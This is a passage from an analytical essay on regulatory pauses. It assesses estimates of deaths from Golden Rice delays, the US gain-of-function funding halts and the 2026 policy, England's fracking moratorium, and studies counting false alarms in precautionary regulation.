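| Vitamin A supplements | Reach 40 to 93 percent of children and protect 70 percent of those |
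| Beta-carotene in the grain | 6.3 micrograms per gram |
| Share surviving storage and cooking | 65 percent and 60 percent |
| Conversion to vitamin A | 3.8 micrograms of beta-carotene make 1 of vitamin A |
| Child's daily need | 400 micrograms of vitamin A |
| Uptake | Up to 70 percent of home-grown rice, half of that after eight years |
| Launch without opposition | 2006 in the Philippines, 2009 in India, 2013 in Tanzania |

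In India in 2021, for example, about 665,000 young children died. Thirty-seven percent of children were deficient in vitamin A, and in the model this deficiency caused 145,000 of the deaths. Supplements would protect some of the children, which leaves 84,000 deaths. By then Golden Rice would have reached a third of the deficient children. It would meet only 19 percent of a child's daily need for vitamin A, but the model includes 37 percent of the full benefit, on the theory that the first doses help most. That gives about 10,400 lives saved. Olvera then subtracts a quarter because trial results differ on how much vitamin A reduces child deaths, which leaves 7,800.

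The range of 71,000 to 141,000 reflects only this difference between trial results. Other inputs affect the estimate at least as much, and the table shows how her formula's results change with them.

| Change | Child deaths |
|---|---|
| None | 106,000 |
| Uptake reaches 35 percent, not 70 | 53,000 |
| Deficiency in India matches a 2016–18 survey | 67,000 |
| Every launch comes five years later | 37,000 |
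| All three of these changes | 12,000 |
| 13 percent of beta-carotene survives storage, not 65 (no other change) | 40,000 |

Uptake below Olvera's ceiling is quite likely, because she based that ceiling partly on IR8, a rice that spread quickly through the Philippines from the 1960s. IR8 gave farmers much bigger harvests, but Golden Rice gives them no extra grain to sell, and its colour is unfamiliar. In a survey of 333 Filipino adults, reliable information and confidence that shops would stock the rice most increased people's willingness to eat it, according to ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026). But survey answers about eating the rice are a poor guide to what farmers would plant.

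The deficiency figures also look high. In the model, about 40 percent of Indian children were deficient in 2017, but a national survey from 2016 to 2018, which Olvera cites in a footnote, found 17.5 percent. The survey used a newer method, so some of the gap may come from measurement rather than a real decline. The model's death count also suggests the figures are high. Even after subtracting children protected by supplements and taking off the final quarter, the model leaves about 63,000 deaths from the deficiency in India in 2021. The Global Burden of Disease project, which estimates causes of death, put the worldwide total that year at around 17,000.

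A later launch reduces the total sharply because adoption starts slowly and the count stops in 2024. Child deaths were also falling, so the early years of a launch would have mattered most.

Olvera herself points out that storage is a problem. The study she cites found that about 60 percent of the beta-carotene remained after three weeks but only 13 percent after ten. Her figure of 65 percent is therefore reasonable for families who eat their rice soon after the harvest but too high for those who store it for months. Adjusting for storage, along with the other three changes, would bring the total below 5,000.

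Some errors could instead make the estimate too low. The figure of 6.3 micrograms is midway between field results from the Philippines (3.6) and Bangladesh (about 9). If farmers everywhere had grown rice as rich as the Bangladeshi lines, the total would rise to 132,000. But most of the doubtful inputs seem too favourable, and a true total between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands seems more likely than 106,000.

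Olvera's estimate of 210,000 to 425,000 blinded children is much weaker. She multiplied the estimate of deaths by two and by four, based on a ratio from the World Health Organization, so any error in that estimate carries over. She also counts 21 lost years of healthy life for each blinded child, which assumes that these children usually live for decades. If more than half die within a year, many of them may also be counted among the deaths.

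### Cowpea in Nigeria

Wesseler later led a similar study of African crops, including a cowpea (black-eyed pea) that resists the pod borer, a caterpillar. Wageningen University's *Unjustified delays in approving biotech crops take thousands of lives* (2017) reports that a one-year delay in approving the cowpea in Nigeria would cost $33 million to $46 million and, in theory, lead to 100 to 3,000 deaths.

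The money estimate is fairly precise because it depends mostly on harvests and prices. The estimate of lives lost varies thirtyfold because it also depends on who would eat the extra cowpeas and how many malnourished children the extra calories would save. The estimate of lives could be too low, since it leaves out the protein in cowpeas and the health benefits of spraying less. Nigeria cleared the cowpea in 2019, two years later than its developers had hoped. Even if regulators caused all of that delay, the estimated loss would range from 200 to 6,000 lives.

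### Breeding problems or regulation?

The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that activists had done little to delay Golden Rice, and that it was late because it was not ready. The plot that protesters destroyed in 2013 was small and only one of several. In trials that IRRI reported in 2014, the rice yielded less than the local varieties farmers already preferred. Indian researchers later found a likely cause. In the line that breeders had been using, the added DNA had landed inside one of the rice's own genes and disrupted the plant's growth. IRRI had to switch to another line, GR2E, which the Philippines eventually approved.

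Genetic Literacy Project's *Activists played ‘no role’ in delaying Golden Rice’?* (2016), from a website that favours GM crops, rejects this account. The best reply is that regulation slowed the breeding. Added DNA lands in a different place each time, and regulators approve each insertion separately. Developers therefore have a strong reason to settle on one line early, and if it yields badly they must repeat years of work. Breeders of ordinary rice plant many lines outdoors and discard the poor ones after a season or two, but GM breeders need a permit for each trial. Wesseler and Zilberman add that regulators wanted developers to remove the antibiotic-resistance genes used to identify altered cells, which took considerable time even though studies had found those genes harmless.

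Philippine records support part of this reply. In December 2015, in a case about trials of a Bt aubergine, the Supreme Court struck down the country's rules for GM crops and stopped all new applications until the government replaced them. It withdrew the ruling seven months later because the trials had already finished. PhilRice then waited 27 months for its field-trial permit. An official told the 2026 ISAAA workshop that each standard evaluation now takes 35 to 40 working days.

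Until 2005 the delay was technical, because the rice had too little beta-carotene. From 2017 developers had a line they were willing to submit, so regulators and courts account for most of the delay since then, although some field trials would have been necessary anyway. The dispute is mainly about the years from 2005 to 2017. If breeding problems explain all of that delay, and the eleven countries would otherwise have launched the rice in 2018, Olvera's formula gives about 9,000 deaths by 2024, even with her other inputs unchanged.

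IRRI's and PhilRice's files could show how much of the delay in those middle years came from regulation and how much from the breeders' decisions. They should show when breeders wanted to plant each trial, when they received permission, how many growing seasons they missed, and how many lines they tested outdoors before choosing the one that failed. If a single season in an open field would have exposed that line's low yield, and the breeders were waiting for a permit to plant it, regulation caused much of the delay. If they had already seen the low yield, their decision to keep working with the line caused most of it.

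A second test would use crops that breeders have enriched with vitamins or minerals by ordinary crossing, which need no GM permits. The time those crops took to go from a promising line to a variety that farmers would grow gives a rough idea of how long Golden Rice would have taken without the restrictions. The comparison would need to allow for the difficulty of the trait, because a plant that already makes some beta-carotene in the part people eat is easier to improve than rice.

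## Gain-of-function research, 2012 to 2026: a pause lifted and then reimposed

From October 2014 to December 2017, the US government refused to fund certain experiments that could make influenza and two other respiratory viruses more dangerous. It then began reviewing such experiments one at a time. In May 2025 a new administration ordered a broader halt, which was still in force in December 2026. As with recombinant DNA, there was a good reason to wait, because an escaped virus could not be recaptured. But both times the government made the restart depend on its own paperwork, which was late.

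### Purpose and danger

In biology, a gain of function is any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Such changes are common in nature, and most experiments that cause them are harmless. The term entered public debate in 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), a briefing for American lawmakers. US policies then used the term more narrowly, for studies of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The disputed experiments might make such a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity.

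Supporters of the research want to know which changes would let an animal virus spread between people. If health officials then saw those changes in a wild virus, they could warn people early and choose better strains for vaccines. H5N1 bird flu is the usual example. About 60 percent of the people known to have caught it in the early 2000s died, but it has rarely spread from person to person.

Critics reply that this research does not lead to vaccines or drugs, and that safer methods could teach as much. They suggest computer models, work with weakened viruses, and vaccines that protect against many strains. Supporters answer that only an experiment with the real virus can prove that it could become a pandemic threat.

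The dispute is hard to settle because it depends on a very small probability. Suppose a pandemic that began in a laboratory would kill ten million people, and a research programme would save 100 lives a year. If the programme has a one-in-a-million chance each year of starting the pandemic, it would cause 10 expected deaths a year and be worth having. If the chance is one in 10,000, it would cause 1,000 expected deaths a year and do more harm than good.

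Those numbers are invented, but real estimates differ by far more than a factor of 100. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that one laboratory's work on a virulent, transmissible flu would cause an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths a year. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who had done such work, replied that he had calculated an outbreak would take billions of years to occur. Good records of laboratory accidents would narrow the gap, but the Congressional Research Service found that no single body collects them.

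### The voluntary halt of 2012

In late 2011 two groups with NIH funding, one of them Fouchier's, announced that they had made H5N1 viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days so that governments and the public could discuss them.

The pause, planned for 60 days, lasted a year. The researchers resumed work in January 2013, and the US government published new policies for research on dangerous pathogens the following month (Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*). The pause gave people time to argue and officials time to write rules, but it did little to establish how likely an escape was. That question was still open when the government imposed its own pause in October 2014.

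### The funding pause of October 2014

Laboratory accidents set off the second halt. In 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the NIH campus. Neither incident involved gain-of-function research, but both made officials less confident that even the best government laboratories could contain dangerous pathogens.

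On 17 October the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible through the air. SARS and MERS are coronaviruses that can cause severe pneumonia. In a question-and-answer sheet the next month, the U.S. Government (2014) said that agencies had stopped work under existing contracts and asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. It also urged privately funded researchers to pause.

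The pause did not cover computer models, isolated genes or tests of natural strains, unless the tests were likely to make a strain more dangerous. Officials said that flu surveillance should continue. But the pause covered every influenza virus, including mild ones, and it left many researchers unsure how to proceed, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. Its boundary was unclear, like that of the strep A rule, although this time scientists could ask their funding agency for a ruling.

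NIH first identified 18 projects at 14 institutions and asked the lead scientists whether the pause applied to their work. The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. When the pause ended, NIH's director, Francis Collins, said that it had halted 21 projects and that the agency had made exceptions for ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some of the MERS projects aimed to develop an animal model for testing drugs and vaccines. The Congressional Research Service could not determine with certainty which projects had ultimately stopped.

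The government promised to end the pause once it adopted a new policy on gain-of-function research, which it aimed to do in less than a year.

| Step | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory board's recommendations | April 2015 | May 2016 |
| New policy | July 2015 | White House guidance in January 2017; health department's rules in December 2017 |

The pause lasted 38 months. Officials had promised to write a document by a set date, but the promise did not specify what they first had to find out about the danger. It also had no sunset clause, so nothing happened when they missed the date.

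### The study and the advice that ended it

NIH commissioned a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to study the risks and benefits. There was too little data on laboratory accidents to estimate the absolute risk reliably, so Gryphon mainly compared altered viruses with natural ones. Its report could show which experiments would add the most risk, but it could not settle the argument between Lipsitch and Fouchier.

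Gryphon could have done this desk work while the laboratories stayed open, so the pause was not needed to get the information, unlike in the textbook case for waiting. The pause did prevent some of the riskiest experiments for three years while officials decided what to do. The benefit of that was large if Lipsitch's estimates were near the truth and almost zero if Fouchier's were.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, used Gryphon's study in its recommendations. The board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. It advised the government to review those projects before funding them, and said some studies should not go ahead because their benefits could not justify the risk.

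The White House turned this advice into guidance for agencies in January 2017. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, took another eleven months to write its own rules, and NIH lifted the pause only then. The officials had decided that they could judge the research case by case, although no experiment or accident record had shown that it was safe.

### Four reviews in seven years

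The HHS system became known as P3CO, short for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". NIH's scientific reviewers first judged a project's scientific merit. Staff at the funding institute then decided whether the project was likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, which is a pathogen made more transmissible or more virulent that could probably spread widely and cause serious disease. They referred projects that they judged likely to do so to a group of HHS officials, who weighed the risks and benefits and asked whether a safer method could answer the same question. The institute made the final funding decision and could attach conditions.

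The group reviewed four projects in all, according to ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page from the HHS office in charge of emergency preparedness.

| Referred | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | How H7N9 bird flu could spread through the air | Acceptable with changes; money released in 2019 |
| 2018 | How bird flu viruses spread between mammals | Acceptable with changes; money released in 2019 |
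| 2019 | Part of a network of flu research centres | Risky part not funded; the rest went ahead |
| 2024 | Not disclosed | Nothing funded |

The group's two rejections out of four suggest that it took its work seriously. The small total is harder to interpret, and both critics of the pause and people who wanted stricter rules can cite this record to support their views.

### Did the pause hold back useful work?

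The first two projects in the table are the best evidence that it did. Both had passed scientific review in 2013, and both lost their gain-of-function funding in October 2014. The pause lasted 38 months but delayed this funding by more than four years, because NIH did not refer the projects for review until 2018 and the money was not released until 2019.

The public lost less than it would have if the laboratories had sat idle for four years, because the scientists spent the money on other, less risky flu research. The loss was the difference in value between that research and the paused work.

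Nobody has measured that difference. At its first meeting after the announcement, the advisory board heard that gain-of-function research could help scientists detect new strains quickly and eventually develop better treatments and vaccines (NSABB, 2014). These were expected benefits, and critics of the pause would have a much better case if they could point to a vaccine that it delayed or a dangerous strain that health officials missed because of it.

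MERS is a somewhat better example for critics of the pause. Researchers needed a suitable animal for testing vaccines against a virus that was killing people in the Middle East, and the pause initially covered some of that work. The exceptions limited the damage, but they also suggest that the original scope was too broad. The pause may also have led young scientists to choose other fields or moved projects abroad, and those losses would not appear in any list of suspended grants.

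### Was the replacement too weak?

People who thought so could point to several gaps. P3CO depended on funding officials to refer projects that they might want to support. Only HHS set up such a review. It did not publish its assessments or report how many scientists withdrew a project after referral, and at one point the web page listing approved projects disappeared. The rules also applied only to federally funded work. In 2023 Gryphon estimated that the private sector did about a quarter of American research on human pathogens.

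Critics objected to the definitions too. P3CO left out surveillance and vaccine development, which protected useful work but also exempted experiments that might be just as risky. It also applied only to pathogens likely to cause serious disease. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in The New York Times that some critics wanted to cover more viruses because COVID-19 had caused a catastrophe while killing only a small fraction of the people it infected.

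The most bitter argument is about NIH-funded research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the Chinese city where COVID-19 first appeared. NIH reportedly decided that neither the 2014 pause nor P3CO covered one of these studies. Some people think NIH should have stopped or reviewed it. Others reply that the study did not make the virus more transmissible, since the original virus could already infect human cells.

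However the pandemic began, the Wuhan study shows how much depended on a funding agency's reading of its own rules. The pandemic's origin is still in dispute. In December 2024 the Republican majority on a House subcommittee concluded that a laboratory or research accident was the likely cause. The subcommittee's Democrats said that both an accident and a natural origin remained plausible.

Defenders of the old system argued that existing policies were adequate because few gain-of-function projects on pandemic pathogens existed. That would explain why there were only four reviews, but so would officials failing to refer borderline projects. An independent panel could have distinguished between these explanations by checking a random sample of the grants that NIH had not referred.

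There is better evidence that oversight was weak than that the pause did harm, because the gaps were built into the oversight system and the benefits lost to the pause were mostly speculative. But both complaints can be right, since officials stopped some work in 2014 that had little to do with pandemics, and from 2017 they relied on a review that outsiders could hardly check.

### The 2024 policy and the order that stopped it

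In May 2024 the White House published a replacement for P3CO, to take effect a year later. Category 1 covered research on listed dangerous agents if someone could misuse the research. Category 2 covered work that could produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. This work required review by the scientist's institution, the funding agency and the agency's parent department, if it had one. Unlike P3CO, Category 2 included viruses likely to cause only moderate disease, and experiments that weakened people's existing immunity.

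The new rules were narrower than an earlier proposal that had worried many scientists, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Lipsitch, a leading critic of the old rules, gave the new ones an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that they were much clearer, but he was disappointed that the government still would not give the public detailed information about risky projects.

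Scientists never found out whether the 2024 policy would work. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. He directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, but the office took 441 days.

Two days after the order, NIH stopped accepting new applications for such research and withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy (NIH's *Implementation Update*). That July, the Congressional Research Service wrote that it was unclear whether the older rules still applied to research the 2024 policy would have covered. The order was meant to tighten oversight, but it therefore made the oversight of some research less certain for more than a year.

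### Forty suspended projects

In the summer of 2025 NIH suspended 40 projects it had identified as possible dangerous gain-of-function research. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news story in *Science*. Scientists do not usually consider tuberculosis a pandemic threat, because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics. Some of the other projects studied the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses, without using pathogens directly. NIH later suspended at least several more projects.

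Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards. Officials had flagged twelve of them because the order's definition included making a pathogen resistant to treatment. Most of the suspended studies used standard methods to identify genes that help the bacterium survive antibiotics or the immune system. The group cited a Washington Post report that NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies to the list after the agency's own reviewers judged them safe. He had also flagged 172 more awards for possible suspension.

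Treatment Action Group wants more money for this research, so it is not a neutral judge of the research's value. But its account of the risk matches what scientists told Science, and the decision to overrule NIH's reviewers needs an explanation.

The delay cost could be considerable even if most of the projects would have led nowhere. Tuberculosis killed about 1.3 million people in the year before the suspensions. Suppose the suspended studies together had a 2 percent chance of leading to a treatment that would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and the suspension delays that treatment by a year and a half. The expected loss is

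1.3 million × 0.1 × 1.5 × 0.02 = 3,900 deaths.

The 2 percent is a guess, and the answer changes in proportion to it. The suspension also has some benefit, because a drug-resistant strain could infect laboratory staff and the people around them. But a slow, treatable disease is very unlikely to cause a disaster on the scale that justified halting the bird flu experiments.

### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

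The replacement policy has the date 20 July 2026, though the government released it eight days later. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that is intended to produce, does produce, or has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful
2. weakening immunity to it, or the effect of a vaccine
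3. making it resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

The first outcome includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life.

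Research is banned only if it produces one of these outcomes and could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a wave of hospital admissions that overwhelms the health system. A study of drug resistance in tuberculosis might well meet the third item on the list, but officials could reasonably decide that a slow and treatable infection would not overwhelm hospitals. The study would then be legal to fund.

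Earlier policies relied partly on lists of pathogens, while this one can apply to any microbe that harms a living thing. It also bars federal money for life sciences research in "countries of concern" and allows risky research in other countries only after a check on local oversight. Purely computational work remains legal unless it involves a country of concern or an organisation or person on a government list.

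A project that might produce one of the seven outcomes counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. The scientist and an institutional committee must first assess its risks and benefits and plan how to avoid the banned outcomes. A new independent body then reviews the project, within 90 days if possible, and recommends whether the agency should fund it. Projects that respond to a declared emergency or are critical to national security can have a faster review, which should take no more than 30 days.

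The body must publish its members' names and report each year on its recommendations. Every applicant for federal life sciences money must state in writing whether the proposed work falls under the policy, and the body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers. Outsiders needed an audited sample like this to judge P3CO. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their current grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

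### The government's case and the objections

The NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. The government argues that some experiments are so risky that no plausible benefit could justify them, wherever they take place. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said in The Wall Street Journal that funding agencies would no longer evaluate their own work.

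That second argument addresses a real weakness of P3CO. The new policy also applies to every federal agency that funds life sciences, and institutions with federal money must report any privately funded work that falls under the definitions. However, the review body only makes recommendations, so the agencies still make the final decision. Laboratories with no federal money remain outside the rules, and according to the policy, banning their work would require a new law.

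The American Society for Microbiology objects that the banned categories are too broad and will weaken the country's response to outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, who would rather spend money on safer laboratories and better training than risk "prohibiting research to detect, prevent, and treat illness". The society represents the scientists whose work the policy restricts. Its alternative would reduce accidents but would not stop someone from using a published result to do harm.

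Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy was meant "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease (Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). That intention is hard to prove, but a chilling effect is likely either way. Gronvall points out that scientists run experiments because they cannot always predict the results. Under the policy, a scientist who fails to recognise and report an unexpected banned result can lose federal funding for five years. A laboratory that depends on that money has good reason to avoid borderline experiments, even ones the review body would have approved.

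Lipsitch's criticism carries particular weight because he has wanted stricter rules for more than a decade. He welcomed the 2014 pause and cautiously supported the 2025 order. Now at Stanford, he told Reardon that the ways officials could apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". This is because officials could interpret the second condition for a ban very differently. One could decide that almost no experiment would have significant consequences for society, while another could decide that almost any work on a human pathogen might. The agencies' guidance should reduce this uncertainty by including examples of research that does and does not meet the condition.

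### The guidance due in November

The policy gave funding agencies 120 days to issue that guidance. The deadline was 17 November 2026 if counted from the policy's date, or 25 November if counted from its release. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still listed the guidance as something institutions should watch for. No agency was reported to have issued it by 5 December.

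The agencies may not consider themselves late. Another passage in the policy gives them 180 days to issue implementation guidance, which would run to mid-January 2027. The policy does not explain how the two deadlines relate.

The review body was due within 90 days, by late October. In early December ASPR said only that a federally funded research centre would run it and that details would follow.

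Both delays prolong the suspension, which lasts until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review process exists. If the agencies miss the January date too, it will continue. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* confirms that the projects NIH identified in 2025 will stay paused until its own requirements are in place. Some of the scientists on those projects have now waited about 17 months for a decision on whether their work was dangerous.

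The White House science office must review the policy at least every four years, which is a long interval given how fast AI develops. That requirement covers the policy as a whole, and NIH has no similar deadline for releasing or cancelling the suspended projects. A tuberculosis study that the new definition would probably allow can therefore remain on hold because nobody has reviewed it yet.

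## Restrictions lifted too soon, and how often warnings prove false

Governments can also lift a restriction too early, as some critics say the United States did when it ended its gain-of-function pause in 2017. Fracking in England is a clearer example, because the government had set a condition for restarting. In 2019 it halted fracking until it had "compelling new evidence" about earthquakes. In September 2022 it lifted the halt without that evidence, then reimposed it five weeks later.

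### From a traffic light to a moratorium

Fracking, or hydraulic fracturing, pumps fluid into rock at high pressure to crack it and release the gas inside. The fluid can also make nearby faults slip, which causes tremors. From 2012, British regulators controlled this risk with a "traffic light" system. If fracking set off a tremor of magnitude 0.5 or more, the company had to stop pumping for at least 18 hours. People can't feel a magnitude 0.5 tremor, so the limit served as an early warning.

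Cuadrilla ran the UK's only active shale gas site, at Preston New Road in Lancashire. Fracking the site's first well in autumn 2018 caused more than 50 tremors, according to the website Resilience. Cuadrilla resumed fracking on 15 August 2019, and a tremor of magnitude 1.55 followed on 21 August, as Power Technology's *UK government imposes moratorium on fracking* reports. On 26 August a tremor reached 2.9, the largest that fracking had caused in the UK. The magnitude scale is logarithmic, so the ground moved about 250 times as much as it would in a tremor at the 0.5 limit (10^(2.9 − 0.5) ≈ 250). Cuadrilla was not pumping at the time. Tremors can continue after pumping stops, so the traffic light system could make a large one less likely but could not rule it out.

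The regulator, the Oil and Gas Authority, suspended work at the site. It had been studying the first well and concluded that nobody could accurately predict the probability or size of fracking tremors with the technology available. In early November ministers announced the moratorium, described in the UK government's *Government ends support for fracking*. Companies already needed the government's consent to frack, and rather than pass a law, ministers adopted a presumption against giving it, while promising to consider each application on its merits.

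Ministers said fracking had to be "safe, sustainable and of minimal disturbance" to people nearby. This standard was much vaguer than the traffic light's 0.5 threshold, because it did not specify how accurate a forecast had to be or how strong a tremor people should have to put up with. The Conservatives' 2019 manifesto seemed to demand even more. According to the left-wing blog Left Foot Forward, it promised to resume fracking only if "the science shows categorically that it can be done safely".

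### What the geologists reported in 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine and gas prices rose, Cuadrilla's chief executive called for an end to the moratorium. In April 2022 the business secretary, Kwarteng (2022), asked the British Geological Survey for a short report on the science within three months.

The geologists delivered their report on 5 July. They found that new ways of analysing seismic data could help to manage the risk but needed further work (British Geological Survey, *Scientific report published*). In a passage that leaked before publication, they wrote that forecasting the tremors "remains a scientific challenge" (Smith and Forrest, 2022, *Fracking ban to be lifted despite scientists ‘advising UK that forecasting earthquake*). The government published the report on 22 September and confirmed the same day that it would lift the moratorium.

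The report clearly did not meet the 2019 test. Ministers in Liz Truss's new government instead argued that the energy crisis justified tolerating more risk and disturbance. That is a reasonable kind of argument, because people lose more from a restriction when the thing it holds back becomes more valuable. But it was an argument for weakening a test that people living near the wells had been relying on.

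Ministers also said that geologists needed more wells to get better data. Gans similarly argues that some of AI's harms show up only in use. The fracking moratorium had closed the country's only source of new shale gas data, which made the test for lifting it harder to meet. A trial at one or two sites with a strict tremor limit could have supplied data without allowing fracking in the rest of England.

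It is unclear how much gas the country stood to gain. Salvador Acha, an engineer at Imperial College London, said that studies showed a low potential for British shale gas (Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the British Geological Survey’s fracking review*). Richard Tice, a Reform MP, has argued that companies' investment of more than £200 million proves that they believed the reserves were large. It probably does, but the companies could have been wrong.

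The government restored the moratorium on 27 October for political reasons. Many Conservative MPs disliked fracking, and a vote on it on 19 October was chaotic. Truss resigned the next day, and her successor, Rishi Sunak, said he would keep the manifesto promise. The episode shows how easily a government can set aside its own evidence standard. But no company fracked a well while the moratorium was lifted, so the episode provides no evidence about the harm that might follow.

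### A moratorium on its way to becoming a ban

The moratorium is still in force in December 2026, as a policy rather than a law. In November 2025 the government decided to stop issuing new onshore oil and gas licences in England, while leaving existing licences under the moratorium (Drill or Drop, *Government ban on new onshore oil and gas licences*, 2025). On 4 November 2026 it introduced a bill (UK Parliament, *Energy Independence Bill*, 2026) that aims to block fracking projects permanently (Holder, *Energy Independence Bill*, 2026). In early December the bill had only reached its second reading, the first full debate (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *Energy Secretary to protect Britain from “broken” energy system*, 2026).

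If the bill passes, better earthquake forecasts will no longer be enough to restart fracking under new licences. The ban is part of a wider policy against new oil and gas licences, so a halt that began because of tremors would continue for a different reason. That policy may be good, but the tremors at Preston New Road do little to justify it. Bostrom fears a similar outcome for AI, in which a temporary moratorium becomes a permanent ban.

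Some residents think the moratorium is too weak. It covers only operations that inject more than 1,000 cubic metres of fluid in one stage or 10,000 in total. Hayhurst (2026) reports in *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking* that companies want to use smaller amounts at three English sites. The energy minister Martin McCluskey told MPs that there was no clear evidence that such work causes tremors people can feel. Alison Hume, whose constituency includes one of the sites, said there was strong evidence that it carries the same risks as larger operations. A limit on tremors would handle this disagreement better than a limit on fluid, because it would stop small operations only if they caused tremors above the limit.

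### Four false alarms out of 88

Individual cases can't show whether governments are more often too cautious or too relaxed. The best-known attempt to count false alarms is Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter published by the European Environment Agency in 2013. An earlier volume from the agency described only dangers that governments were slow to act on. Its editors invited industry to send examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable.

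Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm, most of them from a handful of publications. For each case they checked what regulators had done and what scientists now believed. They relied on international expert reviews where these existed, on national reviews if there were none, and otherwise on journal articles.

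Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. They took "high confidence" from a scale used by climate scientists, on which it means a probability of 67 to 95 percent. They sorted the cases that did not meet this definition into five groups.

| Reason for rejecting the case | Example |
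|---|---|
| The risk was real | Acid rain |
| Scientists were still uncertain | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Regulators never acted | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | Nitrites in cured meat |

The first two groups each held about a third of the cases. Only four of the 88 passed:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had more maize planted because it wrongly expected a disease, southern corn leaf blight, to return.
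- In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which officials believed could cause cancer in people.
- The FDA was reluctant to allow food irradiation, which kills germs and makes food last longer.

The swine flu decision looks better when judged by what officials knew. The virus had infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom died, and it resembled the flu of 1918. As far as scientists knew, a major epidemic had followed every new flu strain. The government set aside $135 million for vaccine, while the 1968 pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of such a loss, the money was well spent if the chance of a pandemic was above about 7 percent. This calculation leaves out the vaccine's side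 effects, and the programme caused some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Others thought that distributing it would then take too long.

### Why the count may be too low

Hansen and Tickner's count doesn't support their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with dangers that regulators missed. The 88 cases are complaints about regulation, so four out of 88 is the share of complaints that passed their tests for a false alarm, not the share of all restrictions that were unnecessary. They would also need to count missed dangers in the same way, but the agency's editors had chosen those as case studies.

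The uncertain cases could also change the result greatly. A third of 88 is about 29, so there were roughly 29 real risks, 29 uncertain ones and four false alarms. False alarms make up 6 percent of these 62 cases if every uncertain risk is real, and 53 percent if none is.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox doubts that all the risks classed as "real" exist. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), he criticised an earlier version of *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He objected that it treated deliberately pessimistic regulatory assumptions as true values and took disputed statistical links for proven causes. He argued that even a nonexistent risk could count as real under such criteria.

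A bigger problem is that a restriction can be excessive even when the danger is real. Hansen and Tickner classed acid rain as a real risk because it had damaged some sensitive high-altitude forests in the eastern United States, but that damage doesn't settle whether the controls were worth their cost. Their definition of a false alarm also leaves out how long a restriction lasts. A rule against a real danger would not count as a false alarm even if it stayed in force for decades after safer methods had made it unnecessary.

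Several well-known restrictions would probably fail the definition for one of these reasons.

| Restriction | Probable classification |
|---|---|
| NIH rules for routine work with K-12 bacteria | False alarm |
| FDA rule on strep A | Uncertain, because nobody has ruled out the risk to the heart |
| EU halt on GM crop approvals | Not counted, because no rule ordered it |
| Suspension of US tuberculosis studies | Real risk, because a resistant strain could infect laboratory staff |
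| English fracking moratorium | Real risk |

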